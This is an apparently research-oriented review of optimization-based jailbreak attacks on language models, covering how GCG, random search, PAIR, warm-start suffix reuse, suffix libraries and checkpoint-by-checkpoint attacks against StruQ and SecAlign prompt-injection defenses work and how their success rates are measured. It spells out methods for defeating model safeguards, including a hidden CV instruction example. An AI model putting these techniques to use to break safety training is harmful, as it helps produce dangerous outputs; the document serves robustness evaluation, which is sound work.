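# Warm-started jailbreak optimization and what attack cost shows about robustness

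## How optimized jailbreaks work and how their success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI language model comply with a request its developer fine-tuned it to refuse, such as a request for malware or for help with violence. Users have been looking for jailbreaks since the first public chatbots. People write some of them by hand, using role-plays and fictional framings. Others come from a computer search, in which a program repeatedly alters a piece of text, checks the model's reaction to each version, and stops when the model complies. Researchers run these searches to measure robustness, which is how well a model's refusals hold up against someone trying to break them. The result depends a lot on how long the program searches and what text it starts from.

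In a related attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in data that the model reads, and the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from its whole input. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker as a malicious user in a jailbreak and a malicious third party in a prompt injection. Both can use the same kind of search to find an attack.

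### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix to append to it, a string of tokens that usually ends up looking like gibberish.

GCG guides its search by scoring how likely the model is to open its response with an agreeing phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to...". Scoring whether the answer is harmful would be harder, because a request has many possible harmful answers, the attacker doesn't know them in advance, and checking for one means generating a full response each time. Both Zou's and Carlini's groups found that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The phrase has to repeat the request because a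 suffix could make "Sure" likely just by containing an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

Write *q* for the request, *x* for the suffix and *t*₁ to *t*ₕ for the *h* tokens of the target phrase. The token-forcing loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{h} \log p(t_i \mid q, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Each term is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the phrase, given the request, the suffix and the phrase's earlier tokens. If the model assigns 1% to every token of a ten-token phrase, the loss is about 46. At 90% per token, the loss is about 1, and the model would produce the whole phrase roughly one time in three. The goal of the search is to lower the loss.

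Optimizing a suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. A program attacking an image classifier can change a pixel slightly and check whether the attack improves, but it can only replace a token with a different one. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the method by Zou, Wang and colleagues, explains that models like Meta's Llama have about 32,000 possible tokens. A suffix with 20 positions can therefore be changed by a single token in about 640,000 ways, far too many to try at every step.

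So GCG makes a shortlist. The program runs the model forward on the current text and then backward to get a gradient, which estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line near the current token, and swapping in a different token is a long jump, so it can be badly off. GCG uses it only to pick the 256 most promising tokens at each position, 5,120 swaps in all. It then draws 512 of these at random, builds 512 suffixes that each differ from the current one by one token, and runs the model on every one of them to get the true loss. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix and the next step begins. (Nothing in the published algorithm requires the winner to beat the suffix it replaces, so the loss can go up from one step to the next.)

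Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps. For one request to one model, that takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text), plus 500 forward-and-backward passes for the gradients. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran GCG with the same settings and give the same figure in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Zhang and Wei (2024) report in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* that this takes tens of minutes per request.

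Not all GCG experiments use these numbers, though. Zhang and Wei used 256 candidates per step for 20 steps, or 5,120 candidate passes, a fiftieth of the original number. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, kept the 500 steps but cut the batch size to 128.

GCG's initial suffix is a row of exclamation marks, which barely changes the model's response. This is a cold start, because the initial suffix carries no information about what works. A warm start instead begins with text that has already succeeded elsewhere. GCG can also search for a universal attack, a single suffix that works on many requests, by adding up the losses over a set of requests. Zou and colleagues got better results when they introduced the requests one at a time, adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

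A very low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak, because the loss covers only the opening words of the response. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes responses that open with the target phrase and then refuse. It also describes pseudo-harmful responses, such as code in which a function has a dangerous name but does something safe. A person or another system therefore has to read the rest of the response.

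### Attacks that need less access

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text, according to the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

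Random search needs only the model's output probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a version that changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if the response becomes more likely to open with a chosen word such as "Sure". Each step uses one query, while a GCG step uses 512 forward passes and a gradient. But with no gradient to guide the changes, the search was allowed up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. Targeting a single word was probably enough because the suffix sat inside a handwritten prompt that already pressed the model to answer the request. Another language model can write the attack with even less access. In PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, an attacker model proposes a prompt in ordinary language, the target model (the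 one under test) answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker revises the prompt. PAIR needs only the target's text and stops after at most 90 queries. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot, a successful run took 34 seconds on average. Comparing PAIR's 90 queries with GCG's 256,000 somewhat overstates PAIR's efficiency, since each PAIR query involves a complete written answer plus the attacker's and judge's output, while GCG's queries generate no text. A fair comparison has to convert both into a common unit such as floating-point operations.

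### What counts as a success

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge decides that the attack succeeded within a stated budget. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Measuring ASR also requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers study attacks both to prepare for real adversaries and to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. If a model's weights are secret, white-box access may be unrealistic for the first purpose but still appropriate for the second.

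The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends on the judge. Zou and colleagues judged GCG by checking responses for stock refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces a list of 29 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and an attack counts as successful if the response contains none of them. The rule can therefore count nonsense as a jailbreak and a fully compliant answer as a failure because it mentions that the act is illegal.

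Chao and colleagues checked six automatic judges against the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them real jailbreaks. The phrase rule wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless responses and missed 16% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard anyway because they thought a judge should above all avoid calling benign behavior a jailbreak. If these error rates carry over to other tests, an attack that really succeeds on 10 requests in 100 would have a measured ASR of about 29% under the phrase rule and 12% under Llama Guard. An attack that succeeds on 50 would score about 54% and 30%.

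Published success rates for GCG differ by more than that on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, a 2023 model that researchers still use as a test bed. Zou and colleagues report 56% with a separate search for each request, and Xu and colleagues report 54%. Xiao and colleagues get 43.7% from a single suffix, optimized on 20 requests and tested on 200. Chao and colleagues, with the full 256,000 queries per request, get 2%. They used a different judge and different requests, and they gave each model its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) where it had one. The published numbers do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

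A reported ASR can just as easily leave out how much effort the attack took. In the table below, four evaluators each test a different model and report an ASR of 20%. The figures are invented, and every search scores 512 candidates per step.

| Evaluator | Starting suffix | Steps per search | Searches per request | Forward passes per request | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exclamation marks | 500 | 1 | 256,000 | 20% |
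| B | Exclamation marks | 50 | 10 | 256,000 | 20% |
| C | Suffix that worked on another request | 20 | 1 | 10,240 | 20% |
| D | Exclamation marks | 5,000 | 5 | 12,800,000 | 20% |

D's model looks much more robust than the other three. Breaking it on a fifth of the requests took 1,250 times as many forward passes as breaking C's model, although C's count excludes the compute used to find the earlier suffix. A and B used the same number of forward passes, but B made ten attempts at each request and counted the request as broken if any attempt worked. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is usually called success@k. If the attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, each of B's short searches would succeed only about 2% of the time. All four models would look equally robust to a reader who saw only the last column.

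### What a failed search leaves open

A successful search produces a string that anyone with access to the model can run to read the answer for themselves. If the judge was right about the answer, the string proves that the model has a weakness. A failed search shows only that this search did not find a weakness from its starting point and within its budget. A standard GCG run scores only 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

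In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tried two earlier search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna. The better one made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, they tested both methods on GPT-2, a small older model, using cases where they had already established by brute force that a solution existed. ARCA solved 11% of these cases and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they reached only 31% and 10%. The searches were weak, so their failure on Vicuna was very little evidence that it was robust. The researchers conjectured that a better text search would break models of this kind.

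When Zou and colleagues ran both GBDA and GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, GBDA succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 99%, so an evaluator who used only GBDA would have reported that the model was very robust.

GCG's failures are also doubtful evidence of robustness, because a different search may succeed. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it failed on 44 of 100 against Llama-2, but a single universal suffix from the same optimizer worked on 84 of 100 held-out requests. The universal search took more compute, since each step scored candidates on up to 25 requests, so the gain may come from the larger budget rather than the method. Xiao and colleagues came closer to isolating the method by keeping the total at 500 steps. They split GCG's single run into ten short runs of 30 steps and four continuations of 50, and changed the rule for choosing which suffixes to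 keep. Success on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama-2, while two newer methods succeeded on all of them, including every request on which GCG had failed.

A failed attack can still be useful evidence. Carlini and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a search should first succeed on cases where a solution is known to exist. A model that resists such a search has passed a harder test than one that resisted GBDA, though NIST cautions that evaluations may miss weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

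## Starting the search from text that worked on another request

A program that has found a working suffix for one request can append it to the next request and continue the search from there instead of restarting from a string of exclamation marks. The suffix could also come from an earlier checkpoint or a different model, but in the experiments below only the request changes.

### Why one request's suffix can help with another

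A request for malware and a request for a phishing email have different target phrases, but both phrases begin with the same words, such as "Sure, here is". GCG's loss therefore splits into a part for the first token and a part for the rest:

$$L(x) = -\log p(t_1 \mid q, x) \;-\; \sum_{i=2}^{h} \log p(t_i \mid q, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The first term measures how likely the model is to open with "Sure" rather than a refusal, and all requests share this target. The second term includes the words that repeat the particular request. If most of the difficulty lies in the first term, a suffix that solves it for one request leaves much less to optimize for the next. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) bases its warm start on the premise that the searches for different requests have components in common.

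Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of each token in the target phrase and found that the first one is the bottleneck. On Llama-2, a search that targeted only the first token brought its loss close to zero within 100 steps. An ordinary GCG search, which targets the whole phrase, still had a first-token loss above 10 at that point. For a single request, a loss of 10 means the model gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of about 1 in 22,000. But after 100 steps of the first-token search, the suffix still jailbroke few requests, and the success rate rose only when the search moved on to the full phrase.

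### Four methods and how they compare with a cold start

The simplest method is self-transfer, from Andriushchenko and colleagues. They ran random search on an easy request and used the resulting suffix to warm-start the search on harder ones. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, a cold search succeeded on about half of 50 requests and a warm search succeeded on all of them. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the response the highest possible score. Both searches placed the suffix inside the same handwritten prompt, which succeeded on none of the requests by itself. On Google's Gemma-7B, the warm start raised the success rate from 84% to 100%. On Llama-3-8B, both searches reached 100%, so a warm start could only save steps. With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 steps, and fewer than 10% took as many as 4,000. Since 4,000 steps on Llama-3-8B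 took 21 minutes on one data-center GPU, 200 steps would take about a minute.

Self-transfer helped little against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The attack got harmful answers to 12% of requests, compared with 8% for the handwritten prompt alone. When the researchers switched to a prompt that contained an example of a harmful answer, they succeeded on 90% of requests without any search. They point out that R2D2 had been trained to refuse one particular format, a request followed by a suffix. A suffix carried over from another request keeps that format, so the same training defends against it.

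Jia and colleagues applied the same idea to GCG. They first tracked GCG's progress against Llama-2 on different kinds of request and found that fraud requests were easy to jailbreak and requests for pornography were hard. Their method, easy-to-hard initialization, picks a random fraud request, finds a suffix that makes the model comply with it, and starts all the other searches from that suffix. They tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. Adding only this change to GCG raised the ASR on Llama-2 from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64.

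The warm search's average step count may leave out failed searches. Another variant in the same comparison averaged 955 steps, so the limit was presumably at least that high. If the 32% of requests on which the warm search failed had run that long, they alone would have pushed its average above 300. So either the average covers only successes, or some searches stopped early because the response passed a first check and then failed a later one. Some of the 14-point gain in ASR may also come from the stronger search that produced the source suffix, rather than from the starting point alone. Jia and colleagues found that suffix with I-GCG, their improved version of GCG, which uses a longer target phrase and can change several tokens per step.

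DeGCG, a two-stage method from Liu and colleagues, first searches for a suffix that makes the model open with a word like "Sure" on many requests, rather than just one. The second stage starts from that suffix and searches with the full target phrases. Liu and colleagues searched on 41 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and tested the resulting universal suffix on 159 others. The two stages together had 500 steps, the same as the GCG search they compared against. This comparison is the cleanest of the four because the 500 steps include those used to find the starting point.

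On Llama-2, DeGCG doubled the ASR on the test requests, from 19.5% to 39.0%. The gain was smaller on models that were easier to break, from 69.4% to 81.1% on OpenChat-3.5 and from 81.2% to 86.2% on Starling. There was no gain on Mistral (84.4% and 84.3%). In another experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the first stage on all kinds of request and the second on one topic, such as cybercrime or misinformation. On Llama-2, this beat GCG on five of six topics, even when GCG also searched on that topic alone.

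They also built long starting suffixes by repeating a short one. A 20-token suffix from a 500-step search had an ASR of 19.5% on the test requests. After they repeated it four times and searched for another 500 steps, the ASR was 54.7%. Some of that increase comes from the suffix's length, since ordinary GCG with an 80-token suffix reaches 34.6% in 500 steps. A fair estimate of the gain from repetition is therefore at most about 20 points, and some of those may come from the extra 500 steps.

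The fourth method keeps a library of suffixes and picks one for each new request. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, call it Compliance Refusal Initialization (CRI). To build the library, they ran a separate 500-step GCG search on each of 25 HarmBench requests. For a new request, the program computes the loss for each of the 25 suffixes and starts from the one with the lowest. The researchers also tried two smaller libraries, one with a universal suffix for each of five groups of requests with similar meanings, and one with a single universal suffix for all 25 requests.

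They tested these on 50 other HarmBench requests. To make the starting point matter more, they let GCG score only 16 candidates per step instead of 512. The results on Llama-2 were as follows.

| Starting suffix | ASR | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 |
| Exclamation marks | 50% | 185 |
| One universal suffix | 58% | 197 |
| Random choice from the library of 25 | 78% | 122 |
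| Lowest loss among five group suffixes | 98% | 3 |
| Lowest loss in the library of 25 | 100% | 2 |

Choosing the right suffix mattered about as much as having a warm start at all. Searches that started from a random suffix in the library of 25 needed a median of 122 steps, compared with 2 for searches that started from the suffix with the lowest loss. One reason may be that many of the suffixes were bad. LeVi and colleagues list a success rate of 44% for the searches that built the library. If that rate refers to each search's own request, 14 of the 25 suffixes had failed on the request they were optimized for.

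A starting point's initial loss partly predicts how many steps the search needs to succeed. For each request, LeVi and colleagues ranked 18 starting points by initial loss and by steps to success. The median correlation between the two rankings (1 is a perfect match) was 0.74 on Llama-2 and 0.46 on Vicuna. Random tokens were an exception, since they began with a lower average loss than exclamation marks but did much worse.

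CRI's advantage is also smaller when the attack is already easy. On Vicuna, every starting point reached an attack success rate of at least 96%, so the main benefit of the best choice from the library was speed, with the median falling from 30 steps to 3. With 64 candidates per step instead of 16, a random choice from the library came close to the lowest-loss choice, and the single universal suffix matched or beat the other warm starts.

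A bigger problem is that the 50% and 100% in the table come from the phrase rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal as a success. When LeVi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the Llama-2 responses, none of the starting points they checked scored above 20%. The library still scored highest, so the warm start does seem to help. But most of the responses behind the 100% were probably not harmful answers, and "two steps" mostly measures how long it takes to stop the model from refusing in the usual words.

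### Do all attacks push the model in the same direction?

LeVi and colleagues explain their results in terms of the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so subtracting one list from another gives a direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Changing the activations along this direction can switch refusals on or off.

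LeVi and colleagues propose that a successful attack moves the activations away from refusal along a compliance direction, which is similar for different requests. A good starting suffix would then work because it has already moved the new request most of the way. To measure the direction at layer *l*, they average the activations over requests with the jailbreak suffix and subtract the average without it:

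$$\Delta a^{l} = \frac{1}{|A^{l}_{\text{jail}}|}\sum_{a \in A^{l}_{\text{jail}}} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|A^{l}_{\text{base}}|}\sum_{a \in A^{l}_{\text{base}}} a$$

Here each *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the instruction, and the final direction is the average over all layers.

They computed this direction for GCG on Llama-2 after every 100 steps and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The directions at steps 100 and 500 had a similarity of 0.91, and all other pairs were between 0.92 and 0.98. For warm starts built with 100 to 500 steps of search, the similarities were 0.98 or 0.99. The attack also moved further from the refusal direction as the loss fell. Across six points, taken every 100 steps from 0 to 500, the correlation between the loss and the similarity to refusal was 0.98.

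These measurements support the explanation less than they seem to. The explanation is about different requests moving the same way, but the similarities compare one step of the search with another after averaging over requests. If half of the requests moved in one direction and the other half in a completely different one, the average would still be nearly the same at every step, and the similarities would be close to 1.

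The direction also appears too early to explain why attacks succeed. In the test on 50 requests, only half of the cold searches succeeded, and half of those took more than 185 steps, so by step 100 the search had broken at most about a quarter of the requests. If the activation measurements used the same settings, the direction was already 0.91 similar to the final one by then, while most attacks were still failing. In that case the direction can't separate success from failure, although the distance moved along it might.

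The correlation of 0.98 is also hard to interpret, because the loss falls and the model moves away from refusal during a search, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same 500 steps will correlate strongly. Six averaged points can't show that one causes the other. A causal test would add the compliance direction to the activations without a suffix and check whether the model complies, or remove it with a suffix and check whether the warm start stops helping. LeVi and colleagues ran neither test. Arditi's result is causal evidence that the refusal direction affects refusals, but it doesn't show that this direction is why one request's suffix helps with another.

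The search results only partly fit the explanation. If there were a single direction and suffixes differed only in how far they moved a request along it, the suffix that moved requests furthest should be the best start for nearly all of them, and choosing separately for each request would add little. LeVi and colleagues don't report how often the program picked the same suffix, so their results don't show whether the library contains one excellent suffix or different suffixes that suit different requests. The poor result of the single universal suffix doesn't settle this either, because the search that produced it had mostly failed, with the suffix working on only 4% of a separate set of requests.

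They did find that the direction depends on the attack. An embedding attack searches over the numbers that represent tokens instead of over the tokens themselves. On a DeepSeek model, a warm start from GCG reduced this attack's median from 20 steps to 14.5, while a warm start from another embedding attack reduced it to 10. The shared first token is a simpler explanation for most of these findings. All the searches try to make the model open with the same word, so a suffix that does this for one request often helps with others, whether or not the activations always move in the same direction.

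### Sharing the cost of the first search

A warm start saves effort only if the attacker has more than one request. Suppose the first search starts cold and takes 500 steps, and each later search starts from the first search's suffix and takes 50 steps. Then *n* requests take 500 + 50(*n* − 1) steps in total, compared with 500*n* if every search starts cold.

| Requests | Total steps, all cold | Total steps, one cold and the rest warm | Warm total per request |
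|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 550 | 275 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 950 | 95 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5,450 | 54.5 |

The attacker runs the first search once, and each further request then takes 50 steps. The warm start cuts the total number of steps by 89% for 100 requests but saves nothing for a single request. Reporting "50 steps per request" is therefore nearly accurate for an attacker with 100 requests but understates the effort tenfold for an attacker with one. The exception is an attacker who can download a working suffix, because whoever published it has already run the first search.

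CRI needs much more computation up front, because building its library takes 25 source searches of 500 steps each, or 12,500 steps in total. LeVi and colleagues put this at 3.75 GPU-hours. For 500 requests to Llama-2, they estimate 7.15 hours with the library, including the time to build it, and 32 hours from a cold start. These estimates use an average of 23 steps per warm search and 212 per cold search. At those averages, the library saves steps overall only after 66 requests, more than the 50 in their own test.

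But the average of 212 steps covers only the cold searches that succeeded. The other half failed after using all 500 steps, and including them raises the average to about 356. At that average, warm starts save as many steps as it took to build the library after 38 requests. For the 50 test requests, the warm searches and the library together took about 13,600 steps, while the cold searches took about 17,800 and broke half as many requests by the phrase rule.

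LeVi and colleagues also tested whether a cold search catches up when given another 500 steps per request. On Llama-2 it didn't. If they used the same 50 requests, this is a fair comparison of total steps, because 500 more steps on each of the 25 unbroken requests comes to 12,500, exactly the number used to build the library.

Steps are also a poor unit for comparing compute across papers, because the number of candidates per step varies. Building the whole library took 25 times as many steps and gradient passes as one standard GCG search on one request. But with only 16 candidates per step, it took fewer candidate passes, 200,000 compared with 256,000.

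### Other ways a warm start can look better than it is

Omitting the source search from the step count matters less when there is only one such search. Jia and colleagues don't report how many steps it took to find their fraud suffix. If it took 1,000, spreading them over 50 requests would add 20 steps to each and raise the average from 64 to 84, still far below the 510 steps of a cold start. The unreported total could be larger if they had to try several requests before they knew which kind was easy. The same uncertainty applies to self-transfer, because researchers often learn that a request is "simpler" only by running searches on it.

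If the source request is also one of the test requests, the program starts that test with a suffix that already works, so success there isn't evidence that the suffix helps on other requests. Jia and colleagues don't say whether they excluded their fraud request from the 50 they tested. If they included it, the overlap could account for at most 2 percentage points of the 14-point gain. Overlap would matter far more for a library of 25 suffixes, but LeVi and colleagues kept their source and test requests separate, as did Liu and colleagues.

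Separate requests can still be nearly the same. AdvBench contains duplicates, which Jia and colleagues removed before choosing their 50 requests. When LeVi and colleagues drew both source and test requests from AdvBench, the single universal suffix that had done badly on HarmBench succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama-2, with a median of one step. Similarity between requests may explain part of that result, but it can't explain the whole benefit of warm starts, because suffixes from AdvBench also had high success rates on HarmBench for both Llama-2 and Vicuna.

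Choosing the starting suffix after seeing the results is harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator tries ten starting suffixes on the same 50 requests, and each suffix has a true average success rate of 40%. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 51%. If the evaluator reports only that one, the warm start will appear to add 11 points, which will disappear on new requests. Choosing the suffix on one set of requests and testing it on another avoids this problem. CRI's rule also avoids it, because the rule uses only the initial loss, not whether the attack succeeded. Applying the rule takes 25 forward passes per request, about as much computation as one or two of CRI's small steps. That is negligible compared with a cold search, but not compared with a search that takes a median of two steps.

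The same risk applies to the choice of method. The single universal suffix was the worst of the warm starts against Llama-2 on HarmBench and one of the best on AdvBench. LeVi and colleagues report results for all three libraries, but a researcher who reported only the best one for each set of requests would make CRI look more reliable than it is.

They also suggest using warm starts to measure robustness: a model would count as more robust if building a library that helps with new requests took more source requests or longer searches on them. This would capture the one-time effort of building the library, which an ASR leaves out, but it would still measure resistance to only one kind of attack. R2D2 would probably score very well, since a suffix from one request barely helped with the others, yet a different prompt jailbroke it on 90% of the same requests without any search.

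## Starting the search from a weaker version of the same model

A warm start can also keep the request fixed and change the model. The program first attacks a version of the target that complies easily, uses the resulting suffix to start a search on a slightly more resistant version, and repeats this until it reaches the target. Mathematicians call this a continuation or homotopy method and use it on many other hard optimization problems.

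### Following a solution as the problem gets harder

Suppose *f* is hard to minimize and *g* is easy. A homotopy is a function that changes smoothly from one to the other as *t* goes from 0 to 1:

$$H(x, 0) = g(x), \qquad H(x, 1) = f(x)$$

The solver minimizes *H* at *t* = 0, raises *t* a little, and searches again from the solution it just found. If the solution moves only slightly each time, every search is short. A search that begins directly on *f* can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse although much better solutions exist elsewhere. But continuation can also run into trouble if the solution jumps as *t* rises, because the previous solution is then a poor starting point.

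A model's weights can change smoothly, but a suffix can't because it is made of discrete tokens. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan et al., 2025; first released October 2024) uses this difference to find jailbreaks. It treats the loss as a function of both the weights and the suffix. Whereas GCG changes only the suffix, this method first holds the suffix fixed and fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests, saving its weights along the way. It then attacks the saved versions in reverse order, from the most compliant back to the original. Each search tries random token replacements and keeps the best one.

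The test used 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Random replacement alone succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Llama-2 and 47.0% to Llama-3-8B. Attacking the weaker versions first raised these rates to 99.5% and 76.5%. GCG also improved on Llama-3-8B, from 59.0% to 77.5%. The exception was AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts. Its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 19.5% to 14.5%.

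The 1,000-step limit understates the effort because Wang and colleagues don't count the steps spent on failed attempts. To avoid attacking hundreds of saved versions, the program tries one about halfway back to the original, and if that fails, it tries a weaker one. The fine-tuning adds less effort, since it took about 20 minutes for all 200 requests, while 1,000 steps on a single request took about an hour.

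The method is also of limited use to a criminal, because anyone who can fine-tune the weights this way already has a compliant model and needs a suffix only to attack someone else's copy of the original. But it is useful as a measurement, because it shows that working suffixes for Llama-2 existed for nearly every request and that random search from a cold start had failed to find most of them.

### Two defenses against prompt injection

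Defensive fine-tuning starts with an undefended model and gradually makes it more resistant, and developers can save checkpoints along the way that serve as weaker versions of the final model. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) introduce Checkpoint-GCG, which attacks these checkpoints in order, starting each search from the result of the previous one. They tested it on two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, and propose that developers use it to audit models before release.

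Both defenses train a model to follow the instructions in one part of its input and ignore any in the rest. In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the application sends its instruction and the untrusted data separately. Ordinary software joins the two with reserved separator tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. The researchers then fine-tune the model on normal examples and on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data, which the correct response ignores. With this defense, every handwritten attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time, but GCG's success rate on Llama fell only from 97% to 58%.

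Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ does only half the job. It makes the correct response more likely, but a model has so many possible responses that this does little to make obeying the injection less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same input *x*. One response, *y*⁺, answers the real instruction, and the other, *y*⁻, answers the injected one. A frozen copy of the model from before the training serves as a reference. For any response *y*, let *g*(*y*) be its log probability under the model in training minus its log probability under the copy. The loss is

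$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\,]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls as the correct response becomes more likely, relative to the injected one, than it was under the copy. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the injected response dropped to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

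When the models were defended with SecAlign, GCG succeeded on 0% of test prompts to Llama-3-8B and 1% to Mistral-7B. The researchers assumed a strong attacker with white-box access, but warned that untested attacks might still work. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a later paper on breaking such defenses, also describes GCG's success rate against SecAlign as close to zero.

Both groups score attacks with a harmless phrase. The test prompts come from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, 208 of which come with data. The researchers add an instruction to the end of the data telling the model to print the word "Hacked", and the attack succeeds only if the response begins with that word. This avoids most of the problems with judges in jailbreak research, because nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and a response that begins with the word has already done everything the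 attacker wanted. But the test is narrow, since a suffix that makes a model print one word might not make an AI agent forward someone's email.

### Attacking the checkpoints in order

Checkpoint-GCG begins with the undefended model and a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. It runs GCG until the model prints "Hacked", then continues from that suffix on the next checkpoint. If it hasn't succeeded after 1,000 steps, or if the best loss has barely changed for 250 steps, it moves on with the suffix that had the lowest loss. The attack counts as successful only if it works on the finished model.

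SecAlign's fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B produced 898 checkpoints. Many are almost identical to their neighbors, so attacking all of them is wasteful. Yang and colleagues got the best results by keeping the checkpoints where the training gradient was large, meaning the weights were changing quickly. They compared several cutoffs on 20 prompts.

| Checkpoints attacked | ASR | Average total steps per prompt |
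|---|---|---|
| 898 (all) | 100% | 4,228 |
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

With only five checkpoints, the model changes so much between them that a suffix found on one is of little use on the next. The attack therefore works only if the model changes fairly gradually between checkpoints, and an auditor who had saved only a few could wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

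Yang and colleagues offer a rough mathematical explanation. Let *f*(*s*; θ) be the log probability that a model with weights θ prints the target when the suffix is *s*. If one training update with learning rate η takes the weights from θᵢ to θᵢ₊₁, then approximately

$$f(s; \theta_{i+1}) \approx f(s; \theta_i) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta f(s; \theta_i)^{\top} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i)$$

where ℓ is the defense's training loss. That loss penalizes obeying the injection, so the two gradients tend to point in the same direction and their product is positive. Each update then makes the suffix a little less effective, and GCG only has to make up the small difference.

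They also assume that the best suffix varies continuously with the weights. That can't be true of discrete tokens, since the best suffix must stay the same for a while and then switch to a different one. The attack can still work as long as some working suffix for the next checkpoint is a few token swaps away, and its progress suggests that one usually is. It spent most of its steps on checkpoints from roughly the 10th to the 50th training update and needed few for the later ones.

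The researchers also tried each intermediate suffix on the finished model to see what the suffixes were doing. Suffixes from the same stretch of training shifted the model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the input) from the user's instruction to the injected one. The researchers averaged the shift only over attacks that eventually succeeded, so the result describes successful searches but doesn't show that the shift causes success.

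### The same number of steps from a cold start

A search over 102 checkpoints takes far more steps than an ordinary GCG run, so a higher success rate could simply reflect more computation. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues ran GCG twice on the finished model, starting from exclamation marks each time. One run had the usual 500 steps, and the other had as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used in total on the same prompt. They used 50 AlpacaFarm prompts for each model. The success rates against SecAlign were as follows.

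| Model | Cold start, 500 steps | Cold start, equal step limit | Start from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

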